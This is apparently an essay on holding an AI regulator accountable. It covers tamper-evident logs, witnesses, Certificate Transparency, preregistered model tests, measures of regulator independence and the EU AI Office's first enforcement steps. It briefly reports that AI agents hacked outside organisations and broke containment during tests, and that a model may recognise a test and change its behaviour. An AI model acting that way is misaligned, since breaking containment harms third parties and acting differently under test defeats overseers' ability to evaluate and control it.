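A **consistency proof** shows that the body has only added to the log. Suppose the log had three entries yesterday, with the root *H*(P || L3), and has seven today. The body supplies L3, L4, P and T. An outsider first checks that P and L3 produce yesterday's root, then uses all four hashes to calculate today's root through the same three steps. If both roots match, the first three entries are unchanged. For a log of a million entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes.

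### Why witnesses have to compare copies

Both proofs are useful only if everyone has the same root. A dishonest body could keep two logs. It could show the complainant a log that includes the complaint and show everyone else a log that omits it. Both logs would pass their own tests. Laurie and colleagues warn that their system does not solve this problem by itself.

Witnesses are outside organisations that check whether a log's operator is showing different versions of the log to different people. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness remembers the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only if a consistency proof connects the two. An honest witness that has signed one version of the log will therefore refuse to sign a conflicting version.

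Outsiders should accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it. Suppose there are seven witnesses and two of them might be dishonest. If the rule requires five signatures, any two groups of five share at least three witnesses, and at least one of those three is honest, so two conflicting versions cannot both get five signatures. If the rule required only four, the two groups might share only one witness, who could be dishonest, and both versions could pass. In general, a rule of *N* signatures from *M* witnesses is safe against *f* dishonest ones if 2*N* − *M* is greater than *f*.

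The witnesses also have to be independent of each other. transparency.dev describes a network of 15 witness devices held by custodians around the world, but says that one team runs the network and that it needs more independent operators. For an AI regulator, the witnesses might include an audit office, a university, a newspaper, a developer and an advocacy group. None of them would need security clearance, because a witness checks hashes without reading the records.

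### Certificate Transparency

The web already uses this kind of log on a large scale. When a browser connects to a secure website, it checks a certificate that is supposed to prove the site is genuine. In 2011, someone hacked the Dutch certificate issuer DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that the attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that website owners can search for certificates they never approved.

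Certificate issuers use the logs because many browsers reject a certificate without signed promises from at least two logs to include it. A legislature could copy this rule by giving a regulator's settlement or closure letter no legal effect until it comes with an inclusion proof, which shows that the document is in the log. Without this requirement, officials would be less likely to log a decision if they had something to hide.

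Chrome is testing a stricter system in which an issuer cannot create a certificate without putting it in a public tree, according to Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026). Slides from transparency.dev summarise the approach as "Log first, then sign", an order that would also suit a regulator's decisions.

A public log helps only if someone reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian issuer Fina created twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses without permission. Fina put them in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice until outsiders pointed them out in September 2025. Cloudflare's monitoring service for customers did not send alerts for this type of certificate, and the company had too many certificates to review by hand. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the twelve. An AI regulator's log would attract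 far fewer readers, so the regulator may need to pay an outside group to monitor it.

Logs also break by accident. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes a log in which a single bit changed, probably because of faulty hardware or a cosmic ray. Ayer's monitoring software detected that the first 65,569,149 entries no longer produced the published root hash. The operator could not repair the log without breaking the hash function. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) confirmed that the error was unrecoverable. Websites kept working because their certificates did not depend on a single log.

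In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log. In four cases a log published conflicting checkpoints, which can be a sign of tampering, but all four resulted from mistakes such as reusing a key for a test log. Conflicting checkpoints are therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of tampering. In six of the failures, a log issued a receipt promising to include a certificate but never included it. A regulator should post its records to at least two logs with different operators, and issue a receipt only once an entry is safely stored.

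In Certificate Transparency, the issuers and the log operators are often different organisations. A regulator that ran its own log would be both issuer and log operator. Valsorda describes a closer equivalent, the Go Checksum Database, in which Google records versions of software packages and users' programs check the inclusion proofs themselves.

### Accountable secret court orders

Frankle and colleagues applied commitments and logs to secret government decisions, using the example of American judges ordering technology companies to hand over users' data. Judges often seal these orders and forbid the companies to tell the users. In 2016, Google received 27,850 such requests from American law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. The public knows this mainly because Google chose to publish the totals.

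In the proposed system, a judge posts a commitment to each order together with the date its seal expires. The law enforcement agency then posts a commitment to the request it sends the company, along with a zero-knowledge argument, which is a short piece of data that proves a statement without revealing anything else. The argument could prove that the account named in the request is the one the judge approved. The company posts a similar argument about the data it hands over. If an agency forged an order, no judge's commitment would match it.

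The arguments were 287 bytes long and took less than half a second to check, though creating one could take a couple of minutes. Frankle and colleagues also designed a way to calculate national totals without any court revealing its own figures. Each judge splits a number into twelve random-looking shares and sends one to each regional appeals court. The courts can combine the shares to calculate the total, but no single share reveals anything. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park had earlier proposed using similar tools for secret law.

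An AI regulator could use a simpler version for incident reports. A developer would post a commitment to the report it files, and the regulator would post one to the report it receives. If the regulator later denied having received a warning, the developer could open its commitment and point to the regulator's matching one, which a developer that had never filed a report could not do.

This works because each side can expose the other. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if the agency and the company agree to post nothing, or to post the same false information. They rely on judges to catch this when the data appears as evidence in court. The problem is worse for an AI regulator, because a captured regulator may share the developer's interest in hiding something, and the case may never reach a court. Complainants, auditors and developers' employees should therefore be able to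 add entries too.

### Checking a model without exposing it

AI researchers have mostly used these tools to check models and developers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of Google's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from the industry group MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute. Google could not see the prompts, and the evaluators could not see the model's internal workings.

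The tests ran inside a secure enclave, a computing environment that encrypts data in its memory so that even the cloud company running it cannot read the data. The enclave's chip signs a hash of the software it is running. Both sides checked that hash before uploading anything, and the code ran only after both approved it. An earlier trial by the British institute and Anthropic used public stand-ins for both the model and the test data, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The Google tests are better evidence because both sides had confidential material to protect.

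The guarantee still depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding. In these tests Google supplied both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators had to trust that chip manufacturers would not help the company they were testing. A regulator would do better to rent the enclave from a provider with no stake in the result.

Other proposals address what happens after a test. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing results in a public registry so that users can check that they are using the model that passed. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) suggests using zero-knowledge proofs to show that an approved model produced a particular output, which could reveal that a developer had swapped models after an audit. *Right to History* (2026) proposes tamper-evident logs of what AI agents do. None of these methods would show whether a minister had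 asked the regulator to ignore a bad result.

### Committing to a test before seeing the result

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks on its own. The regulator has 200 private tasks and a plan that specifies the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and how to count crashed runs. If the model completes 20 or more tasks, the developer must add safeguards before release. If it completes fewer, the regulator will close the case.

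The regulator could proceed as follows:

1. It splits the plan into the rules and the tasks, and makes a separate commitment to each. Opening a commitment reveals everything in it, and the regulator wants to publish the rules but reuse the tasks.
2. It posts both commitments under the case number, gives the audit office sealed copies, and waits for five of the seven witnesses to sign the checkpoint.
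3. The developer provides access to the model only after seeing those signatures, so the regulator cannot have run the test first.
4. The regulator runs the test and commits to the raw results before anyone discusses the decision.
5. After the decision, it publishes the rules and their random value. The cleared reviewer checks the tasks and the raw results.

The model completes 23 tasks, and a minister asks the regulator to be lenient. The regulator cannot pretend that the threshold was always 25, because a plan with that number would not match the commitment. It could still allow the release, but it would have to explain publicly why it ignored its own rule.

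AI researchers already use parts of this procedure. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed its prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts before data collection, and gave any later version its own hash. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) treats a test as void if the researchers depart from the plan without recording the change. In one series, they started the test 18 seconds after committing to the rules. In another, they wrote the rules while the test was running, though before reading any results. Readers can't verify that the researchers hadn't read the results, so a regulator should commit to its rules before it gets access to the model.

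A regulator could also set its methods and thresholds before it knows which model it will test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) fixed its own in March 2026 and later applied them to six models released after that date. Doing the same would make it harder for a regulator to adjust a threshold to suit a particular developer.

The regulator must also log every test it starts. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any single run by luck. If the regulator secretly runs the test five times, the model has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least once, and the regulator could report only a passing run. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) guards against this by counting every audit that starts, including unfinished ones, against a fixed allowance for errors.

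If testers discover a danger that the plan does not cover, the regulator should be free to act on it, provided that it logs the change to the plan and the reasons for it. A reader can also ask whether a plan existed at all. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format for AI evaluations, includes a question about whether the designers registered a publicly verifiable plan before building the evaluation.

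### False, missing and unfair records

Outsiders can use a log to check that a record has not changed since the body posted it, but not that the record was true. An official could log an invented reason for closing a case. In the cyberattack example, a captured regulator could commit to a threshold of 60, or choose tasks that it knows the model will fail.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) similarly argues that logging can support human oversight under the EU's AI Act but does not by itself meet the Act's requirements for it. Records may not help with some problems at all. Rost argues that disclosure works well against trade secrecy but less well when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. Even an honest and complete record of that test would be misleading.

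Random checks can catch some false records. Suppose a regulator closes 200 cases and falsifies the records of 10. An audit office picks 20 cases at random, interviews the staff and the company, and compares their accounts with the log. The office has about a two-in-three chance of picking at least one false record, though the interviews might not expose it. Officials who know about these checks also have a reason to be more careful with the 180 records it doesn't pick.

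Missing records are harder to sample because nobody has a list of them. Consecutive case numbers and a weekly entry for each developer would expose gaps in the log, but would not reveal a phone call that nobody wrote down. Disciplining staff who fail to record a direction, and protecting those who report such failures, would at least give someone present a reason to write the direction down.

Judging whether a decision was fair requires reading the whole file, which the cleared reviewer or a court with access to it could do. The log helps by preserving the reasons the body gave at the time, so the body cannot substitute better ones after someone challenges the decision.

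## Testing whether a body acts independently

A captured enforcement body can give plausible reasons for every decision, so a log of those reasons isn't enough to show that it acts independently. Outsiders have to look for patterns across its decisions or repeat some of the decisions themselves. Political scientists have mostly used an easier method, which is to look at what happens to the head of a regulator when the government changes.

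### Heads who leave after elections

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, collected the dates on which 321 chief executives of 87 regulators took office and left. The regulators came from 17 Western European countries and covered competition, finance, energy, telecoms, medicines, food safety and the environment. Hanretty and Koop used two proxies for actual independence from politicians, both borrowed from research on central banks:

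- **Vulnerability** is the share of government changes that were followed within six months by a new chief executive. An election, a new prime minister or a new mix of governing parties counts as a government change.
- **Turnover** is one divided by the average number of years that chief executives stay.

A higher figure on either measure suggests less independence. The average vulnerability was 0.09 and the average turnover was 0.19, equivalent to a tenure of roughly five years. Hanretty and Koop combined the two measures by rescaling each to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, averaging them and subtracting the result from 1. The combined scores ran from −2.03 to 1.88, with an average of 1.

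Hanretty and Koop used regulators' statutes to score their formal independence, giving more weight to protections that tend to appear together. The weights came from a survey of 175 regulators worldwide, described in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*. Who appoints the head and whether the regulator has exclusive powers did not correlate with the other protections, so they dropped both from the score. Appointments may still matter, but a cabinet that controls parliament gives up little power by letting parliament make them, and a parliament that divides the seats among its parties can produce a very partisan board.

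Hanretty and Koop then estimated how actual independence varies with formal independence, the rule of law and the number of veto players. Veto players are parties or institutions whose agreement a government needs before it can act. The table gives the results of their smaller model. The last column shows each estimate multiplied by the standard deviation, a typical difference between regulators.

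| | Effect of one unit (standard error) | Standard deviation | Effect of a typical difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal independence | 1.05 (0.34) | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Rule of law | 1.23 (0.19) | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Veto players | 0.20 (0.06) | 1.40 | 0.28 |

All three effects are statistically significant. The rule of law matters most, and a typical difference in it is about the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom. Veto players probably help because a minister who wants to punish a regulator may first have to persuade a coalition partner. Based on these figures, formal independence and veto players seem to matter about equally, although Hanretty and Koop rank formal independence higher.

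A legislature can rewrite a regulator's statute much more easily than it can improve a country's respect for law, but it should expect only limited gains from a new statute. Greece's financial markets regulator lost its whole board after the 2004 election. Hanretty and Koop calculate that making this regulator as independent as Germany's would take both rule of law as strong as Norway's and one of the strongest statutes in the sample.

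The link between law and practice is also fragile. The unadjusted correlation between formal and actual independence is only 0.03. Countries with a weaker rule of law may write more protections into their statutes, which would hide the benefit, but this explanation depends on the model being right. When Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a government change instead of six, the effect of formal independence was no longer significant even at the 10% level. Their study is larger than Gilardi and Maggetti's comparison of sixteen regulators and gives more reason to think that legal protections work, but how well they work is still uncertain.

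### Scoring an invented agency

Suppose an agency has been through four changes of government, and its head left within six months of two of them. Its vulnerability is 2/4, or 0.5. If its heads have stayed four years on average, its turnover is 1/4, or 0.25.

Rescaled with the averages and standard deviations in the study, these become:

- vulnerability: (0.5 − 0.09) / 0.14 = 2.9
- turnover: (0.25 − 0.19) / 0.12 = 0.5

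Their average is 1.7, so the agency's combined score is about −0.7, roughly two standard deviations below the average regulator. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from vulnerability.

That score rests on only two departures, so it is weaker evidence against the body's independence than it appears. If heads leave every four years for reasons unrelated to politics, the chance that one leaves in any particular six months is about 1 in 8. The chance that a head leaves in the six months after at least two of four government changes is then about 8%. One of the two heads may simply have retired. An assessor should find out why each left before relying on the score.

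Low turnover is also ambiguous. A head may stay in office for many years because governments don't dare to interfere, or because the head never gives them a reason to. Hanretty and Koop checked the 26 heads in their data who had served at least twelve years. Eighteen ran agencies with a vulnerability of zero, which Hanretty and Koop take as a sign that these heads were not subservient. This is weak evidence, because a head who obliged every government would also survive every election. The biographies are better evidence. Gordon Borrie ran Britain's Office of Fair Trading for sixteen years, mostly under Conservative governments, and later joined the House of Lords as a Labour member. The head of Sweden's environmental regulator successfully opposed his own government's plan to dam a river.

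Neither proxy captures influence from industry. A head who did whatever the largest developer wanted could score perfectly, provided that ministers did not mind.

The main problem in testing AI bodies is the lack of data. Poland's KRiBSI and the EU AI Office both gained their enforcement powers only in the second half of 2026, and waiting for four changes of government could take more than a decade.

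### What complaint and fine counts hide

A new body produces statistics on complaints and fines within a year or two, and both its critics and defenders will quote them. The long dispute over Ireland's Data Protection Commission shows that these counts may reveal little.

In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland's Data Protection Commission were unresolved. It counted a case as resolved only if the commission had sent a draft decision to its counterparts in other countries. The commission objected that it had concluded most of the cross-border complaints it was responsible for, many through a settlement between the company and the person who complained. These claims could both be accurate, because the commission was counting settlements and the council was not. A regulator that settled 980 complaints about locked accounts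 and ignored 20 about a company's business model could report closing 98% of its complaints without having resolved any of the important ones.

The size of the commission's fines is weak evidence to the contrary. By mid-2025 the commission had announced more than €4 billion in fines, more than any other EU data protection authority. But it supervises many of the largest technology companies, so it should have the largest cases. Appeals have also kept most of the money from being paid.

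More importantly, other authorities forced the commission to impose some of the fines. Its draft decision on Meta ordered the company to stop transferring Europeans' data to the United States but did not fine it. Authorities in other countries objected, and the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities sit together, required a fine, which came to €1.2 billion, well over a quarter of the Irish total. In an earlier case against WhatsApp, the commission had proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million, and the final fine was €225 million after the board intervened.

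The drafts are therefore much better evidence than the totals of how the Irish commission behaves, but they don't prove that anyone influenced it. The commission argued that stopping Meta's transfers was enough and that adding a fine would be disproportionate, and an independent regulator could take that position. The board also saw only the cases in which the commission had produced a draft, so readers can learn little from its objections about complaints that the commission settled or left waiting.

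### Comparing cases and dates

An assessor can start by comparing how the body treated pairs of companies that did roughly the same thing. Useful details include how long the body took to write to each company, how much time it gave them to answer, how many extensions it allowed and what penalty it chose. Someone who doesn't know the outcomes should choose the pairs, because anyone who does could easily pick a lenient decision and then search for a harsher one to match it with.

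A difference between two cases can have an innocent cause, such as one company confessing early. A consistent difference across many pairs is harder to explain innocently, especially if it favours a company that the government wants to attract. The comparison of state and federal bank supervisors was unusually convincing because both examined the same banks under the same rules. An AI regulator could create a similar comparison by sometimes giving the same file to two teams.

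The timing of a body's decisions can also reveal political pressure. The assessor should list the relevant political events, such as trade talks, elections and announcements of new data centres, before looking at when the body opened, delayed or closed its cases. Otherwise, the assessor will be able to find an event close to almost any decision.

This test is unreliable when a regulator makes few decisions. Suppose a regulator makes 12 decisions against foreign developers in a year that includes six weeks of trade talks, and none of the decisions falls in those weeks. If the timing were random, the chance of this would be (46/52)¹², or about 23%, so the gap is very weak evidence that the talks affected the timing. With 40 decisions, the chance would be below 1%. Even then, the gap might have another cause, such as a holiday period, so the assessor would need to check whether decisions against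 domestic developers also stopped.

### Deciding a random sample again

The most direct test is to give outsiders the complete file on a closed case and ask them to decide it again. This resembles back-checking private auditors, except that the outsiders repeat a judgment instead of a measurement.

If a share *p* of a body's decisions is improper and outsiders re-examine *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

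1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 5%, re-examining 59 decisions gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one improper decision. If the reviewers find none, they can be fairly confident that the true share is below 5%, but one or two decisions in a hundred could still be improper. Ruling out a share of 1% with the same confidence takes 299 re-examinations.

The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every improper decision they review. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding one in 59 files falls to about 78%, and they need 119 files to get back to 95%. Captured officials may also write better reasons than honest officials do, because they expect someone to check.

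The formula also assumes a large number of decisions. If a body has made 100 decisions and five are improper, reviewers need to re-examine 45 for the same 95% chance. If it has made 20 and one is improper, they need to re-examine 19, so they may as well read all 20.

The reviewers must draw their sample from a list that includes complaints the body dismissed, warnings it never followed up and investigations it dropped. If they see only formal decisions, they will miss the cases where the body could most easily hide a favour.

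Honest reviewers will sometimes disagree with an honest regulator, particularly about whether a developer has done enough to reduce a risk, so the direction of the disagreements is more informative than their number. Suppose two reviewers, working independently, agree with each other but not with the regulator in 12 cases. If the regulator were as likely to be too strict as too lenient, there would be about a 0.3% chance of it being more lenient than the reviewers in 11 or more of those cases. Such a pattern could still mean only that the regulator reads the law less strictly than the reviewers do, but that explanation is much less likely if the regulator is lenient towards only one company.

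Ideally, reviewers would not know which company a file concerns. This will often be impossible in AI, because anyone qualified to judge the file could recognise the model. Reviewers should at least reach their own decision before they learn what the regulator did.

### The AI Office's first months

The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

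On 11 September a Commission spokesman told AI developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models. It had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

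The Office later asked the two companies about every case where a model broke containment, including whether it affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. The Scientific Panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. By late November the Commission had announced no fines or orders to restrict a model under these rules.

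OpenAI and Anthropic are reasonable to compare because models from both broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both received formal requests and then further questions, so nothing public suggests that the Office favoured either. But both are American, so the comparison cannot show how the Office would treat a European developer.

The choice of who received the first requests is harder to judge. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some providers did not get one because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. That could be a sensible way to save time, or a way to spare a favoured company a formal demand. The Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell which. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to the European Commission's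 *Article 91*. If the Commission published the letters after a delay, with trade secrets removed, outsiders could compare them company by company.

The dates provide a little evidence that American tariff threats did not make the Commission wait for President Trump to lose influence before acting against American developers. The Office sent its first requests, and reportedly questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, before Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. The follow-up questions became public after the elections, when the EU hoped that a weakened Trump would make a global AI agreement more likely (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But the panel had met on 9 October to discuss the incidents, which is a simpler explanation for new questions some weeks later. An evaluation, a fine or a recall would anger Washington much more than questions do, so the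 timing of those steps will be a better test.

According to Uuk, several groups and researchers have urged EU leaders to use every enforcement step, up to fines and removal from the market. The absence of fines after three months is not good evidence of capture, because a lack of staff or legal power could also explain it. In June, only 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Office may also lack the legal power to punish the break-ins, because the AI Act exempts some research. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers testing. If they are right, even an entirely independent Office would have to close the cases without a penalty.

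Outsiders could not establish much from two cases even if they had the complete files. If 30% of an enforcer's decisions were improper, two chosen at random would both be proper 49% of the time. Outsiders should therefore review all of the Office's larger decisions for now, and can start sampling with the smaller ones. Mätzler reports that the Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. If the Office logs every submission, it could soon have enough decisions to sample.

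The Scientific Panel has the technical knowledge to review them, but it helped write the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would partly be checking its own work. The Commission can also renew the panel members' terms, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The European Ombudsman, whom the European Parliament elects to investigate complaints about EU institutions, would be more independent. The Ombudsman could draw the sample and hire technical experts who have no part in the Office's cases.

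### Reviews by other countries' regulators

A government can also ask the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international nuclear safety standards, to send a team of experienced regulators from other countries to review its nuclear regulator. The government first assesses its own practices against those standards, as the IAEA explains in its report on a 2007 mission to Japan. The visitors then read documents, interview staff and make recommendations, and a second mission can follow a few years later to see what has changed.

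Visiting regulators know the work and are hard to put off with technical excuses. They also have no stake in the host country's power companies. But they come by invitation, they cannot order the host to do anything, and they may expect the host's regulators to review them one day.

Four years before the meltdowns at Fukushima, the 2007 mission commended Japan for updating its legal and governmental framework, according to the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*. The mission also concluded that the nuclear safety agency was effectively independent of the office that promoted nuclear power, although both belonged to the economy ministry, and suggested making this independence clearer in law.

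Some evidence of a problem already existed when the mission arrived, including the regulators' failure to act on the tsunami risk. A 2011 inquiry also found that safety agency officials had encouraged power companies to send employees to public meetings on nuclear plants, including one in 2006, to make support look stronger. A team that compares laws and procedures with international standards can easily miss conduct like this. The mission's scope was also limited, though a broader one might not have discovered the tsunami problem.

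The mission found a weakness in Japan's inspections, but Japan never acted on it, according to Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator quoted in the news report *IAEA* (2016). Japan also had not invited the follow-up mission by the time of the accident, so the reviewers had no chance to point out that it had not acted.

A second full review in January 2016 examined the regulator that Japan created after Fukushima. The IAEA said this regulator had demonstrated independence and transparency but needed more technical competence. The review team again criticised inspections, and this time the regulator's chairman publicly accepted the criticism. Japan changed the law in 2017 and introduced a new inspection system in 2020.

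An AI version of this review would start with fewer settled standards and few experienced AI enforcers who could serve as reviewers, so some reviewers should come from banking, aviation or nuclear safety. The reviewers should choose which closed files to examine, including cases that ended without action, and interview junior staff without their managers present. The law should require the government to publish the full report and should set the date of the follow-up visit in advance, so that a government embarrassed by the first review cannot avoid another.

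## Correcting the body without controlling its cases

Once outsiders have found a bad decision, someone needs the legal power to change it. But that power can easily become a way to control the enforcement body. A minister who can cancel a mistaken fine can also cancel a justified one, and officials who expect this may never propose the justified fine.

A designer can reduce this danger by giving each kind of error its own remedy and dividing the remedies among different people.

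| Error | Remedy | Who starts it | What the remedy should not allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body acts wrongly, for example by blocking a safe model | Appeal | The company concerned | A politician replacing the decision |
| The body fails to act | Challenge to inaction | Outsiders whom the failure affects | A court choosing the penalty |
| The body acts too slowly | Deadline that sends the case to someone else | Nobody, because it is automatic | Silence counting as approval |
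| An official takes a favour or hides evidence | Inspector general, then removal for cause | Staff, complainants or the inspector general | Dismissal over an unpopular decision |
| The mandate no longer fits the technology | Scheduled legislative review | The legislature, on a fixed date | Changes to the outcome of open cases |

### Appeals, and decisions not to act

Companies usually have good ways to appeal. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission to send an AI developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's answer before fining it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the developer at least 21 days and up to 50 pages to reply. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see all the evidence on the file, though the developer itself may get only redacted versions. In its *Response to AI Office Consultation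 on Detailed Arrangements on GPAI Model Evaluations* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA Europe had called for stronger rights of defence than an earlier draft offered.

The developer's right to see the file does not cover the Commission's internal documents, so the developer would probably not learn from the file if a commissioner had pressed officials for a harsher fine.

The EU's judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. If the Commission orders a developer to withdraw a model, the judges can normally only annul the order, and the Commission then has to decide again. The same division makes sense for an enforcement body, because the court corrects the legal mistake without taking over the case.

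Appeals mostly correct decisions that are too strict, because a company will not appeal a decision that is too lenient. Suppose 10 decisions are too strict and 10 are too lenient. If companies appeal the 10 that are too strict and courts correct 8, 2 strict mistakes remain, along with all 10 lenient ones. Officials who dislike losing in court would learn that lenient decisions are safer for them.

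The AI Act does little about this. It gives only companies that build on a model a formal right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, so a watchdog like the Midas Project has no such right. If a company's complaint leads the Commission to open proceedings, the Commission must let the company comment before closing them, but it might never open any.

Since the Supreme Court's 1985 ruling in *Heckler v. Chaney*, American courts have generally presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Congress can overcome the presumption by specifying when an agency must act. EU data protection law, by contrast, lets people go to court if an authority neither handles their complaint nor reports on its progress within three months.

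An AI statute could give a similar right to companies that build on a model, organisations whose systems a model has attacked, and public interest groups that have submitted specific evidence. The court could order the body to decide by a certain date and give reasons, but not to open an investigation or impose a fine. Competitors might use this right to harass each other, and a body with a few dozen evaluators could spend much of its time answering their complaints. The court should therefore accept a staff shortage as a reason for not pursuing a case if the body says so publicly, which would also show the legislature what work the body's budget did not cover.

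### Delay, misconduct and outdated mandates

Zenner and Koomen suggest legal deadlines for each stage of a case handled by their proposed EU agency, modelled on the 12-to-15-month limits that the EU introduced in 2025 for cross-border data protection cases. If the agency missed a deadline, it would have to notify an independent oversight board. If the delay continued, the case would go to a board of appeal, which could set a binding completion date or refer an unjustified delay to a court.

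This is better than Poland's rule, under which a company's own legal interpretation prevails if KRiBSI does not answer in time. It also gives the agency less reason to rush, because an agency that misses a deadline is first asked to explain why. But a year is still a long time for an AI model.

Delay can also give an enforcer power over a company. Under the AI Act's procedural rules, the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. A developer that faces a possible fine for a decade might agree to other things the Commission wants. Deadlines should therefore apply to closing cases as well as opening them.

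To investigate misconduct, an inspector general should be able to read every file and interview staff without the body's leaders present, but should not be able to change the result of a case. If an official took a bribe in a case, that case should go to a new decision-maker inside the body. The inspector general should not be able to dismiss anyone either, because a politician who controlled the inspector could then control the body.

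The grounds for removal need to be narrow for the same reason. Bruegel notes that the heads of two EU agencies, ESMA and AMLA, can lose their jobs only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the post. Misconduct should include hiding evidence from the appeal court, but not losing an appeal. In the United States, *Slaughter* rules out such limits on removal for the heads of most federal regulators.

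A mandate can become outdated even if everyone in the body behaves well. The AI Act schedules reviews for 2028 and 2029, but the Commission will carry them out itself. A legislature could instead appoint reviewers who have no stake in the result. It should avoid setting the body's powers to expire by default, because companies could then weaken the body by delaying the renewal vote.

### The democratic objection

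A body with all these protections could take a product away from millions of people, and no minister could stop it. Chief Justice Roberts made a similar point about accountability in *Slaughter*, as Germany had more than a decade earlier before the EU's Court of Justice, in case C-518/07.

The governments of Germany's federal states oversaw the authorities that supervised companies' use of personal data. In principle, a government could influence an authority's decisions, or cancel and replace them. EU law required the authorities to act with "complete independence". Germany argued that this meant independence from the companies, and that democracy required officials to take instructions from a government answerable to parliament, especially when those officials interfered with people's rights.

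Advocate General Ján Mazák, an adviser to the Court, recommended ruling for Germany. In *Opinion of Advocate General Mazák* (2009), he accepted that the authorities also had to be independent of the rest of the executive, but argued that scrutiny might help by checking that they acted rationally, lawfully and proportionately. He said the Commission, which had brought the case, had only presumed that scrutiny caused harm and had not shown that any government had abused it.

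In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Germany. It accepted that the governments might only want to ensure that the authorities obeyed the law. However, a government can have its own interest in a case, since it may be a partner in the project that uses the data, want the data for taxation or policing, or want to protect a company that matters to the local economy. The mere risk of political influence was enough to break the rule, because officials might practise "prior compliance", adjusting their decisions in advance to suit whoever could overrule them.

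The Court also said that a complete absence of parliamentary influence was "inconceivable". It distinguished between these controls:

| Allowed | Ruled out |
|---|---|
| Parliament or the government appoints the authority's leaders | The government gives instructions about the authority's work |
| The legislature defines the authority's powers | The government cancels or replaces a decision |
| The authority reports to parliament | Officials under the government check decisions, even if only for legality |
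| Courts review whether the authority obeys the law | Anyone outside exerts indirect influence that could affect its decisions |

Germany's argument was weaker because the officials who supervised data use by its public bodies already answered only to their parliaments, and governments did not normally scrutinise them.

Mazák and the judges disagreed mainly about whether the Commission had to prove harm. The judges' approach is more practical, because officials who comply in advance leave no instruction for anyone to find. But the ruling also removed a reviewer who might have caught lenient decisions that no company would appeal. The Court did not say how common political interference was, so nobody can tell from the judgment whether preventing it was worth losing that reviewer.

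The ruling interprets data protection law, and the AI Act holds most national authorities to a looser standard. The ruling is still a useful model for an AI body because governments have the same reasons to interfere with it.

### A working rule for politicians

The judgment suggests a working rule that elected bodies may change general rules in public and for the future, but may not direct individual cases in private. Politicians have pressured regulators in several ways that test this rule.

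If Commission President von der Leyen ordered the delay of a finished fine against Google, as reported, that would clearly break the rule. Japan's 2023 decision to move the limit on reactors' operating lives into a law run by the economy ministry would clearly not break it, because the change was public and applied to every reactor. The rule therefore lets a legislature make bad safety policy, but voters can at least see who made it.

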